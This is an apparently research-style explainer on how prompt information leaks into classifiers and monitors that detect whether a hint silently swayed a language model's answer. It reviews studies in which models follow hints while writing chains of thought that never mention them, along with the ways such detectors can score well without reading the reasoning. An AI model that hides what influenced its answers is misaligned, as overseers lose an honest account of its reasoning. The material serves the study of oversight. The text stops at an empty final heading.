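# Prompt leakage in classifiers that detect hint influence in model reasoning

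## The detection task and how the prompt can give away the answer

Hint-influence detection is the task of deciding whether a hint in a language model's prompt changed the model's answer. Researchers train classifiers for this because models often follow a hint and then write a justification that doesn't mention it. The classifier uses either the model's response (its written chain of thought, or CoT, plus its final answer) or its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and generates text. But some prompts produce hint-following far more often than others, so a classifier can score well by recognising those prompts, without learning anything from the response.

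### One question, asked twice

In the basic experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added to the prompt. In a typical case from *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026), Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered A to a science question but switched to B when an XML tag in the prompt named B as the correct choice. The model argued for B in its chain of thought and never acknowledged the tag. Other hints attribute the suggested answer to an expert, or insert an earlier turn in the conversation where the model appears to have already picked it.

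Comparing the two answers gives three common outcomes, which Mirtaheri and Belkin name as follows:

- Resistant: the model's own answer was not B, and it keeps its own answer.
- Motivated: the model's own answer was not B, and it switches to B.
- Aligned: the model answers B both times.

Resistant responses are easy to spot, because the final answer isn't the hinted one. The hard part is telling motivated from aligned. Both end in B, and both may contain a perfectly reasonable argument for B. Only in the motivated case is there hint influence: the model gives the hinted answer and would not have given it without the hint. (One pair of runs is a rough guide to this, since models usually sample their answers with some randomness. More careful versions repeat both arms many times and compare rates.)

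Rerunning a question without the hint shows whether the hint influenced the answer, but the experimenter has to know which sentence to delete. A detector is useful outside the laboratory, where the prompt may be a long document and nobody has marked the sentence that swayed the model. Rerunning also requires a second generation, whereas the linear probe in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), once trained, judges hint influence from a single forward pass.

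### How often models mention the hint

Detectors are needed because models don't reliably report the hints they follow. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 responses. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found that they acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged hints about cheating, such as an answer key obtained through unauthorised access, most often, at 79.4%. The rate was 53.9% for an appeal to a Stanford professor and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before.

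These percentages depend heavily on the classifier. Young also ran a second classifier, which first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It put acknowledgement at 82.6% overall and at 97.3% for the professor hint, where Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 53.9%. The gap is probably because the phrase search accepts any matching mention of the professor, while Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

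*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 ordinary trials run in December 2025. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. The 20.7% figure isn't comparable with Young's much higher 69.7%, because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, including those where the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it.

Mehta also tried telling the models to report any hints they saw, as an alternative to a detector. Acknowledgement reached 100%, but in a control with no hints the models reported one 68.2% of the time, and accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. The 68.2% may be inflated, because Mehta detected acknowledgement by keywords, including "hint", and if the control used the same list, "I see no hints" would have counted as a report. Even so, telling models to report hints doesn't look like a usable way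 to detect them.

Models also seem to follow hints silently mainly when the hints are easy to use. According to *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a replication across 11 models from six families, models follow simple hints, such as those that name the answer outright, without acknowledgement at well above the baseline rate. They follow hints that take computation to decode at close to the baseline rate.

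Detection also depends on how much of the model's output an outside reader can see. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only about 28.6% of the answer text that a user would read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Several recent models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, expose only a summary of their reasoning. Researchers outside the developer can judge only that summary and have no access to the models' activations, so research on activations mostly uses open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

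### Three kinds of detector

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks for methods that analyse chains of thought. One task is to detect the effect of the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They compared three kinds of detector, with several versions of the probe:

| Detector | What it receives | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-frequency classifier (TF-IDF) | The text of the chain of thought | A score |
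| Monitor (GPT-5.2) | The text of the chain of thought, a task description, sometimes a few labelled examples | Yes or no, or a rating from 0 to 100 |
| Linear probe | Activations at the last token | A score |
| Attention probe | Activations across nearly the whole sequence | A score |
| SAE probe | Activations recoded as a set of features, keeping each feature's highest value over the sequence | A score |

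TF-IDF weights each word by how often it occurs in one text and how rare it is across all the texts. A logistic regression then learns which words go with which label. This classifier ignores word order and argument, so when it succeeds, vocabulary alone separates the classes. A monitor is a language model that reads a text and judges it, and it needs no training examples. A probe is a small classifier trained on the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. The SAE probe passes those vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

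Where a probe's activations come from matters as much as the type of probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained one set of probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token and another on activations from the end of the reasoning. The early probes cannot have learned anything from the response, because the model had not started generating it.

AUROC, one of two scores that recur in this literature, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports 0.793 for a probe separating Qwen's hint-flipped traces from genuine ones on a set of logic questions, which means the probe ranks a held-out flipped trace above a held-out genuine one about 79% of the time. A baseline built on surface features of style reached 0.607, so style accounts for some of the probe's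 success but probably not most of it. The comparison does not show whether the rest came from the reasoning or from the prompt.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples, regardless of the threshold between yes and no. The other score, g-mean², is the true positive rate times the true negative rate, so it depends on that threshold. A detector that outputs yes at random with probability *p* has a true positive rate of *p* and a true negative rate of 1 − *p*, so its g-mean² is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. A detector that always outputs yes scores zero. A g-mean² below 0.25 can therefore mean that the detector found no signal, or that it found some but the threshold was in the wrong place. Ivanova and colleagues saw the latter in a different task, predicting the confidence a model would state. On a new domain, their attention probe had an AUROC of 0.6 and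 a g-mean² near zero.

On the Stanford-professor task, with test questions from the same source as the training questions, the best monitors reached a g-mean² of 0.77, the linear probe 0.66 and TF-IDF 0.65. These figures adjust the true positive rate for responses that would have given the hinted answer anyway. The adjustment may also raise the score that guessing can achieve, so 0.25 is only an approximate reference point for guessing here. TF-IDF could have reached 0.65 by picking up phrases that models use when they defer to an authority, or by picking up the vocabulary of topics on which this model tends to defer, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

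### Three questions that one score can mix

At least three different abilities can produce a good score on a hint dataset:

- Hint presence: does the prompt contain a hint at all?
- Susceptibility: is this model likely to follow this hint on this question?
- Influence: did the hint change the answer in this particular response?

If the positive examples come from hinted prompts and the negative ones from clean prompts, a classifier can do very well just by spotting a word from the hint, such as "professor". Drawing both classes from hinted prompts, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, removes this shortcut.

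Susceptibility is harder to remove because the variation is real and large. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's data, models often switched to the hinted answer on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but mostly resisted on algebra problems. A planted earlier answer influenced models more than a metadata tag did. Young found that average rates of switching to the hinted answer also varied by model, from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. In pooled data, anything that reveals the dataset, hint type or model therefore helps predict the label. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of the three, which removes those coarse cues but leaves differences between individual questions within a dataset.

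Prompt leakage is the part of a classifier's success at judging responses that comes from information in the prompt, wherever the classifier picks up that information. It counts as leakage because the goal is to detect whether a hint influenced the response. If the goal were to predict susceptibility to hints, using information in the prompt would be appropriate.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives hint-influenced answers to 90% of medical questions and 10% of arithmetic questions. The test set has 50 responses of each kind, each to a different question. A classifier that flags every medical response and no arithmetic response correctly classifies 45 of the 50 influenced responses and 45 of the 50 uninfluenced ones. Its g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.90. But if it were given two responses to the same medical question, one influenced and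 one not, it would flag both, because it uses only the subject of the question.

This problem cannot be detected in some datasets. Mirtaheri and Belkin mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. A given model then produces only one response to each hinted prompt, so the prompt determines the label. Susceptibility and influence coincide in such a dataset, and no score on it can distinguish them.

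### How prompt information reaches the detector

The most obvious way the prompt can give away the answer is through the detector's own input. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave their monitor, GPT-5-nano, the hinted prompt, the chain of thought, the final answer and a description of how the hint works. The monitor in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) also received the problem and the hint along with the response. This is reasonable, because it's hard to judge whether a model used a hint without seeing the hint. But the monitor can also infer from the prompt that the question is obscure, that a professor quoted in the hint sounds authoritative, and that a model would probably follow the hint, so it could reach a fairly accurate verdict without the chain of thought.

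Even if the prompt is withheld, its content can still reach the classifier, because chains of thought restate it. In a companion task, Ivanova and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to judge moral anecdotes from Reddit, with and without a stated user opinion. Both of their example chains of thought open by paraphrasing the anecdote, so a TF-IDF classifier given only the chain of thought still gets the subject matter. Deleting responses that mention the hint does little to prevent this. For two of their three hint types, Mirtaheri and Belkin dropped responses containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata", which removes open acknowledgement of the hint but leaves the text about the question in the remaining responses.

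Prompt information can reach probes by a third route, which isn't visible in the text. In a transformer, each token's vector at each layer takes in information from earlier tokens through attention, and those earlier tokens include the prompt. An activation at the two-hundredth token of the response can carry the subject of the question, its difficulty and the hinted letter, even if the response text mentions none of them. Ivanova and colleagues warn of this problem, which they call "text inversion". When a task hides the start of a chain of thought, later activations still hold much of the hidden text. A probe restricted to response tokens can therefore still use information from the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from the activations at the end of reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

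### Early warning, or a reading of the reasoning

Sometimes the goal is to predict from the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes distinguished responses that would turn out motivated from aligned and resistant ones combined, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. They propose using such a probe to flag risky prompts before generation, since running it takes less compute than generating a long rationalisation. The probe has no information about the response, but this use doesn't require any. A system could hold back the flagged prompt or ask the question again without the suggestion. The relevant test is how accurately the probe predicts motivated responses on new prompts.

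The problem arises when the same kind of score is used to support a claim about the reasoning. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin present this as a point in favour of probing. It also makes the monitor's score hard to interpret, because information available before the first word of reasoning was enough to match it, and the monitor had the prompt too. The monitor may still have got its score from the reasoning, but the comparison can't show whether it did.

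Their late probes beat the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by less for Llama. This is better evidence that useful information builds up while the model writes. That information could still be prompt information that has become easier to decode. By the end of the chain of thought, the model has worked through the question, so its vectors may encode how hard the question was or how unsure the model was about it.

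The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. On a question where the model follows the hint half the time, a susceptibility score is the same for the responses that followed it and the ones that didn't. The distinction matters even more in training. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* describes a linear probe used while training a model to bring its chain of thought into line with its internals. It also keeps a separate behavioural measure, whether the answer switched to the hinted option, to check that the gains aren't artefacts of the probe. If such a probe had learned only susceptibility, and the training rewarded chains of thought that agreed with it, the model would learn to report being influenced by hints on the kinds of question where it usually follows them, even when it had worked out the answer for itself.

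## Labelling responses as influenced by a hint

To train or test a detector, researchers need labelled responses. They get the labels by asking the model each question again without the hint. Some ask once and compare the two answers, while others ask many times with and without the hint and compare how often the model gives the hinted answer. With either method, the responses to a given prompt that end up in the dataset usually all have the same label, so a classifier that recognises the prompt can predict the label without using the response.

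### One answer with the hint, one without

Mirtaheri and Belkin assign one of three labels to a response by comparing the model's final answers with and without the hint. The response is motivated if the model switches to the hinted option, *h*, aligned if it answers *h* both times, and resistant if it keeps an answer other than *h*. A model can also switch to an option that the hint didn't name, but this was uncommon in their data.

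Every option of every question gets its own hinted prompt. Suppose a model answers A to a four-option question when it sees no hint. The prompt that hints at A can produce an aligned response, and the prompts that hint at B, C and D can produce motivated or resistant ones. So each four-option question yields at most one aligned response and up to three motivated ones. The 3,200 training questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, become 12,800 hinted prompts.

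A response that ends in *h* counts as aligned if the model would have picked *h* by itself, and as motivated otherwise. A detector can therefore tell the two apart using only the hinted letter and a good estimate of the model's own preference, without the chain of thought. Both may be available before the model starts writing, because the hint is in the prompt and the activations at the end of the prompt may already encode which option the model would pick without the hint. This is one possible reason Mirtaheri and Belkin's early probes work at all.

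Greedy decoding gives each prompt only one response, so Mirtaheri and Belkin can write the label as *y*(*q*, *h*), a function of the question *q* and the hinted option *h*, with no term for the response. A lookup table from prompts to labels would score perfectly on this data. No question appears in both the training and test sets, so their probes can't use such a table, but they can learn which kinds of question and hint tend to get which label.

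Greedy decoding also hides how close a decision was. If a single token determines the answer, a hint that raises the probability of B from 49% to 51% can produce the same pair of answers as one that raises it from 1% to 99%, and both responses count as motivated.

Comparing a single pair of answers is still unreliable when they are sampled instead of decoded greedily. Suppose a hint points to B but has no effect, and the model answers B half the time with or without it. In a quarter of all pairs, the unhinted answer will be something else and the hinted answer will be B, so the response will count as motivated under the rules. Half of the hinted responses that end in B will get this label only because the unhinted sample happened to give a different answer.

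The labels are uninformative even when the hint does have an effect, because once the prompt and final answer are fixed, nothing else in the response can help predict the label. The unhinted answer is a separate draw, so two responses to the same prompt that both end in B have the same chance of being paired with a different answer. This is true even if one response defers to the expert in every sentence and the other derives B from first principles.

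### Fifty answers with the hint, fifty without

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues argue that someone else should be able to regenerate a dataset's labels from scratch and get roughly the same result. Labels based on single samples don't meet this standard. If a model picks a random number between 1 and 100, it might give 10, 37 or 86, so a single answer is weak evidence of whether the model leans towards low numbers. They propose sampling repeatedly and labelling according to the distribution of answers.

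For both of their hint tasks, they generate 50 responses to each question without the hint and 50 with it. The switch rate is

s = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of hinted responses that give the suggested answer and p₀ is the share of unhinted responses that give it. If the model gives the suggested answer in 10 of 50 unhinted responses and 40 of 50 hinted ones, the switch rate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points.

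The first task pairs Reddit anecdotes with a user's opinion. The anecdotes come from Scruples, a dataset built from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Ivanova and colleagues kept anecdotes with more than 50 votes and more than 80% agreement among voters. One version of the user's opinion suggests that the author is in the wrong, with a sentence such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think", and the other version suggests the opposite.

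The second task uses the Stanford-professor hint. The post gives two sets of cut-offs for it, which go with two different accounts of where the questions came from:

| Dataset | Positive response | Negative response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User opinion, Scruples | Gives the suggested answer; switch rate above 30%; suggested answer in under 15% of unhinted responses | Gives the majority unhinted answer; switch rate below 5% |
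| Professor hint, exam questions | Gives the hinted answer; switch rate above 25% | Gives the majority unhinted answer; switch rate of 2% or less |
| Professor hint, moral dilemmas | Hint-following question; switch rate of 30% or more | Independent question; switch rate of 10% or less |

Each condition has 50 responses, so one response is two percentage points. A Scruples anecdote therefore supplies positives only if the hinted condition has at least 16 more suggested answers than the unhinted one, and negatives only if it has at most two more. Ivanova and colleagues drop the anecdotes in between. This makes the labels more reliable, but detectors are then scored only on fairly clear-cut prompts, while in use they would also have to handle the intermediate ones.

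The gap between the cut-offs is useful because switch rates measured with 50 samples are still noisy. If the model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time without the hint and 40% with it, the true switch rate is 30%. The standard error is about 8 points, so the measured rate will usually fall between 14% and 46%. An anecdote near the upper cut-off can easily land on the wrong side of it. But if the hint has no effect and the model gives the suggested answer 10% of the time either way, the measured rate will almost never reach 30% by chance.

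*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses far fewer samples, labelling responses to Scruples anecdotes from five per prompt. It uses three neutral wordings of each question to avoid mistaking the effect of one wording for the effect of the user's opinion. In one example, about someone who didn't tip when collecting a takeaway, Qwen3.6-27B answered that the author was not in the wrong in 14 of 15 neutral samples. When the user said the author was in the wrong, the model agreed in 4 of 5 samples. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but 4 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

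### Positives and negatives come from different prompts

Ivanova and colleagues describe their professor-hint labels as assigned to individual responses and not to questions, which is true only in a limited sense. A response's final answer determines whether it enters the dataset, but its label depends on the question's switch rate. One label requires a rate above 25% and the other a rate of at most 2%, so each prompt supplies only positives or only negatives.

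For a Scruples anecdote where the model gives the suggested answer in 2 of 50 responses without the user's opinion and 24 of 50 with it, the switch rate is 44%, so the 24 responses that agreed with the user count as positives. The other 26 are dropped because the switch rate is too high for them to count as negatives. The negatives come from other prompts, where the user's opinion made almost no difference. Ivanova and colleagues balance positives and negatives within each prompt in two of their other tasks, but these cut-offs make that impossible here.

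The example is typical of the data. Most positive anecdotes are in the group Ivanova and colleagues call low-sycophancy, where the model gives the suggested answer less than 65% of the time. This group has 136 anecdotes and 3,218 positive responses, or about 24 per anecdote.

Each anecdote appears in only one split, so a classifier can't memorise an anecdote in training and recognise it in the test set. But it can still learn what susceptible anecdotes have in common, such as a subject on which the model has no firm view. The test set has 1,937 responses, but they come from only 55 anecdotes. Because all the responses to one prompt share a label, the independent evidence is closer to 55 cases than to 1,937. The professor-hint test set has 1,218 responses to 119 questions.

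The negative rule requires the majority unhinted answer, which may differ from the answer the user suggested. If a user suggests that the author is in the wrong, and the model answers as usual that the author is not, the response counts as non-sycophantic. The negative class can therefore contain both resistant and aligned responses, in Mirtaheri and Belkin's terms. A classifier could identify the resistant ones if the chain of thought mentions the user's opinion and then disagrees with it. This is much easier than telling sycophantic agreement from sincere agreement.

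When the prompt determines the label, a detector can in principle work without any response. The linear probe in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* uses activations from the last token of the hint sentence, before the model has generated anything, so it can only predict whether the hint will influence the model's answer to this prompt.

### Recognising the source of a question

For the professor hint, Ivanova and colleagues list a pool of 450 exam questions from four sources, with very different mean switch rates:

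| Source | Subject matter | Questions | Mean switch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 198 | 0.41 |
| MedMCQA | Medicine | 102 | 0.58 |
| MMLU | Many academic and professional subjects | 100 | 0.02 |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 50 | 0.00 |

In a dataset built from this pool, a question's source would strongly predict its label. Nearly every positive would have to come from GPQA or MedMCQA, because with a mean switch rate of 0.02 over 100 questions, at most eight MMLU questions could have a rate above 25%, assuming none has a negative rate. A chain of thought about enzyme kinetics or a differential diagnosis would therefore strongly suggest a positive, and one about why ice floats would suggest a negative just as strongly. The mean rates don't show how many GPQA and MedMCQA questions the model answers independently of the hint, so some negatives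 would probably come from these sources too, and a classifier that relied on the source alone would get those wrong.

Ivanova and colleagues describe the MMLU and ARC questions as "largely immune" to the hint. The low switch rates don't quite establish that, because the hint always names the correct answer, which the model may already give without it. They chose this design so that a monitor couldn't find the influenced responses by looking for wrong answers, but it also limits how high the switch rate can be. If the model answers an ARC question correctly in 49 of 50 unhinted responses, the switch rate for that question can't exceed 0.02, even if the model defers to the professor completely.

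The label in such a dataset would largely track how hard the question is for the model. A question can have a high switch rate only if the model often gets it wrong without the hint. A classifier could then appear to detect deference when it is only detecting signs of difficulty, such as technical vocabulary or long calculations.

### Which questions are in the professor-hint data

The post is inconsistent about whether the professor-hint scores come from this pool of exam questions. One passage describes the 450 questions and the cut-offs of 25% and 2%. Another says the in-distribution data (test questions from the same source as the training questions) comes from Daily Dilemmas, a collection of everyday moral choices, with cut-offs of 30% and 10%. The results captions also differ, with one referring to moral dilemmas and a subset of GPQA, and another to maths, science and medical questions.

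Daily Dilemmas looks more likely. The training, validation and test sets contain 603 questions in total, more than the whole pool of 450. They include 322 hint-following questions, more than all the GPQA and MedMCQA questions in that pool combined. The discussion of the results also refers to hint-following on moral dilemmas. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the post also gives a figure of 740 questions from MMLU, GPQA Diamond and MedMCQA, and a pool of that size could contain the 603. The released datasets should show which is correct.

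Whether the data are the exam questions or only moral dilemmas affects how to read the in-distribution scores, such as the 0.65 for TF-IDF. If they are the exam questions, a word-frequency classifier could get much of its score by telling medicine from school science. If they are all moral dilemmas, the classifier would have to use finer differences between dilemmas. Those may still be enough, since the cut-offs place positives and negatives on different questions in either case. The remark that the hint always names the correct answer also can't apply to moral dilemmas, which have no agreed correct answer.

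The five-task conference version of the testbed, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, lists sycophancy among its tasks but not the professor hint. The nine-task conference version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, focuses on out-of-distribution scores on the grounds that in-distribution results often reflect dataset-specific shortcuts. This general warning is consistent with both accounts of the professor-hint data.

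### How many hinted answers the hint accounts for

A switch rate describes a prompt, but hint influence is supposed to be a property of a single response. Sampling responses with and without the hint gives partial information about individual responses. If a model answers B in 20% of its responses without a hint and in 80% with it, some of the hinted responses that end in B would have ended in B anyway, and the two rates limit how many.

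Imagine 100 responses to the hinted prompt, and match each with the response the model would have given in the same circumstances without the hint. Several different sets of matches fit the same two rates:

| Out of 100 matched responses | Hint never pushes away from B | The two answers are independent | Hint pushes away as often as possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B with or without the hint | 20 | 16 | 0 |
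| B only with the hint | 60 | 64 | 80 |
| B only without the hint | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| B in neither case | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Share of hinted B answers that owe it to the hint | 75% | 80% | 100% |

Every column has 80 B answers with the hint and 20 without it. At most 20 of the 80 hinted B answers could have been B anyway, because there are only 20 unhinted B answers to match them with. The other 60 must owe their answer to the hint, and 60 out of 80 is 75%. In general, the share of hinted answers that owe it to the hint is at least

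(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

provided p₁ is greater than p₀. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of causation* (2000), a paper on what data can establish about whether one event was necessary for another. They call the share the probability of necessity. The upper bound is (1 − p₀) / p₁ or 100%, whichever is smaller.

The lower bound requires that the hint be the only systematic difference between the two conditions. Experiments can meet this requirement because the researcher adds the hint and can keep the model, question and sampling settings the same. The bound equals the exact share only if the hint also never pushes the model away from the hinted answer, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This is plausible for an appeal to an expert, but a model might treat a hint as unreliable and reject an answer it would otherwise have given. A negative switch rate on a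 question would show that this happens, but a positive rate doesn't rule it out, because the responses pushed towards the answer may outnumber those pushed away.

The formula also treats the rates as known. If the 20% and 80% are estimates from 50 responses each, the minimum share has a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 86%. More samples narrow that interval but not the gap between the lower and upper bounds, which comes from never observing the same response both with and without the hint.

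Under greedy decoding, each rate is either 0 or 1. For a motivated response, p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 1, so the formula gives 100%. The label is certain, but each prompt has only one response.

### How accurate the positive labels are

Applying the formula to the testbed's cut-offs shows how many positive labels could be wrong. For the user-opinion task, the worst case is a prompt where the model gives the suggested answer in just under 15% of unhinted responses and just over 45% of hinted ones. In that case, at least about two thirds of the positives owe their answer to the user's opinion. This share is so high mainly because p₀, the unhinted rate, must be under 15%.

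The professor-hint rules include no such limit. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer to an exam question just under 75% of the time without the hint and 100% of the time with it. The switch rate is just over 25%, so the question supplies positives. But the guaranteed share is also just over 25%, so nearly three quarters of those positives could be responses that would have given the same answer without the hint. In the equivalent case for moral dilemmas, where the cut-off is 30%, the guaranteed share is 30%. Few questions may be this extreme, but the cut-offs alone don't exclude them.

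Such labels can rank a worse detector above a better one. At the earlier rates of 20% and 80%, if the hint never pushes the model away from B, a perfect detector would flag the 60 responses whose answers the hint caused but not the other 20. Since the label counts all 80 as positive, the detector's measured true positive rate would be 75%. A classifier that merely recognised the prompt would flag all 80 and score 100%. Ivanova and colleagues adjust the true positive rate to allow for answers that would have occurred without the hint. This addresses the perfect detector's 25-point shortfall, but it can't identify which of the 80 labels are wrong.

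### Why the answers don't identify the influenced responses

When a model samples its answers, it isn't obvious what it means for a particular response to have been different without the hint. If the unhinted run uses fresh random numbers, each of the 80 hinted B responses has the same 80% chance of a counterpart that doesn't answer B, so nothing distinguishes 60 particular responses as the ones the hint changed. An experimenter could give every response a definite counterpart by reusing the random numbers from the hinted run, but that counterpart would depend partly on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

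The chains of thought may still differ in ways that matter. One might work out the answer and mention the professor only in passing, while another might abandon its own calculation because the professor disagreed. A detector could usefully pick up that difference, but labels computed from final answers and switch rates can't confirm that it has, because both responses get the same label.

For some other questions, individual chains of thought can be labelled. In a task where a detector predicts the model's stated confidence, Ivanova and colleagues sample 100 exchanges for each prompt and pick the five chains of thought whose confidence scores are furthest from the average. They insert each one into 15 new conversations and test whether the resulting confidence scores differ from the original 100. The label then describes the effect of that chain of thought compared with others from the same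 prompt.

Researchers could run a similar experiment for hints by placing the chain of thought from a hinted response after the unhinted question and seeing which answer the model gives. That would test whether the text leads to the answer, but not whether the hint led to the text. A chain of thought that the model wrote to justify the professor's choice might lead to B every time, whether or not the prompt mentions the professor.

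## Measuring what the prompt alone predicts

A simple way to check for prompt leakage is to train a second classifier to predict the same label without access to the response. Researchers can give this prompt-only baseline either the text of the hinted prompt or the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the baseline has 0.88, the detector's score is weak evidence that it detected anything in the reasoning.

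### The highest score the prompt can give

The best possible prompt-only score depends on how much the share of positive responses varies between prompts. Take the earlier example, in which half the questions yield 90% positives and the other half 10%, and suppose that every question supplies the same number of responses. Then 90% of all positives come from the first half and 90% of all negatives come from the second. A classifier that ranks responses only by question will do the following with a random positive and a random negative:

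- With probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the positive comes from the first half and the negative from the second, so the ranking is right.
- With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, it is the other way round, so the ranking is wrong.
- With probability 0.18, both come from the same half. This is a tie, which counts as half.

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. More generally, let *r* be the share of positives among a prompt's responses, *m* the average of *r* over all prompts, and *D* the average absolute difference in *r* between two prompts drawn at random. The highest AUROC that any classifier can reach without the response is

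AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4m(1 − m))

| Share of positives per prompt | Prompt-only ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| 50% for every prompt | 0.50 |
| 60% for half the prompts, 40% for the rest | 0.60 |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 100% | 0.83 |
| 90% for half the prompts, 10% for the rest | 0.90 |
| Either 0% or 100% for every prompt | 1.00 |

The last row describes the data from Mirtaheri and Belkin and from Ivanova and colleagues, so no score on those data can prove that a detector used the response. Where the ceiling is 0.90, a detector that reliably scores 0.95 must be using the response.

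A trained baseline usually scores below the ceiling, because it has to predict the share of positives for questions it never saw in training. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what the prompt can contribute, and the ceiling is an upper bound. Suppose the baseline scores 0.75, the detector scores 0.85, and the ceiling is 1.0. The detector may have found something in the response, or it may just be better than the baseline at recognising susceptible prompts. To make the second explanation less likely, the baseline should be trained on the same questions as the detector and be at least as powerful a classifier.

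A strong prompt-only baseline shows that leakage could explain the detector's score, but not that it does. If the baseline and the detector both score 0.90, the detector may be using the subject of the question, as the baseline does, or it may be using signs of deference in the chain of thought that happen to predict the label equally well.

### Removing or replacing the response

Other tests change what the detector receives. Researchers can delete the response, replace it or reveal it gradually, and each of these response ablations measures something different:

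| Change | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a new classifier without the response | How well the prompt could predict the label | Gives no information about what the original detector uses |
| Delete or blank the response for a trained detector | How much of the detector's score depends on having the response | The detector never had such input in training |
| Swap in a response from another prompt | Whether the detector's scores follow the prompt or the response | The new response doesn't fit the question |
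| Reveal the response in steps from 0% to 100% | When the information that predicts the label becomes available | Later text may only restate the prompt |

Deleting the response from a detector's input gives a result that is easier to interpret when the score barely changes than when it falls. If a detector scores 0.90 with the prompt and the response, and still scores 0.88 with the response blanked out, it hardly needed the response. If the score falls to 0.60, the detector may have been using the reasoning. But it may also have been identifying the subject of the question from the first lines of the response, which often paraphrase the question. Or the blank response may have been too unlike the inputs it was trained on.

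Deleting the response can't reveal prompt leakage in a detector that receives only the response text. A TF-IDF classifier gives every empty text the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5 whether it relied on words about deference or words about medicine.

For a swap, an experimenter could exchange the responses to two questions, one on which the model nearly always follows the hint and one on which it almost never does. If each prompt's score stays the same after the swap, the detector relies on the prompts. If the scores move with the responses, the result is harder to interpret, because each response contains information about its original question. The mismatch between prompt and response may also affect the scores, so it helps to pair questions on the same subject whose responses end in the same hinted letter. If the detector is a probe, the experimenter also has to run the model over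 the combined text to get new activations.

### Revealing the response in steps

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) studied the related task of predicting whether a model's chain of thought would lead to the correct answer to a maths problem, revealing the response in steps. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with 10,000 training and 1,000 test examples per model and problem set, half of them correct. They trained small neural-network probes on the model's activations before generation and after each 10% of the response. For comparison, they used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, as a classifier with access only to the text.

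Two of their six combinations of model and problem set show how different the results can be:

| Model and problems | Classifier | 0% of response | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, olympiad problems | Probe | 76.4% | 76.5% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama, olympiad problems | BERT | 69.1% | 67.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Mistral, algebra problems (AQuA) | Probe | 64.7% | 65.1% | 67.4% | 80.2% |
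| Mistral, algebra problems (AQuA) | BERT | 60.1% | 63.7% | 68.1% | 71.8% |

These are accuracies, and guessing would give 50%. With 1,000 test examples, the margin of error is about three points, so the small differences in the olympiad rows mean little. On those problems, the probe was as accurate before generation as with the whole response. BERT reached 69.1% from the question alone, so a good part of the signal was available without Llama's activations.

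On Mistral's algebra responses, most of the probe's improvement came in the last tenth of each response. Afzal and colleagues noticed that when Mistral got a problem wrong, its response often included a remark that the question or the answer options might contain a mistake. They suggest that BERT used such remarks as cues, and the probe may have done so too. The response does add information here, but some of that information probably comes from these remarks and doesn't show how the model reasoned.

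A flat curve doesn't show that the final probe ignored the response. The probes at 0% and 100% were trained separately, so they could reach the same accuracy by using different information. The olympiad result shows only that the response wasn't needed to reach about 76% accuracy.

### Hint probes before and after generation

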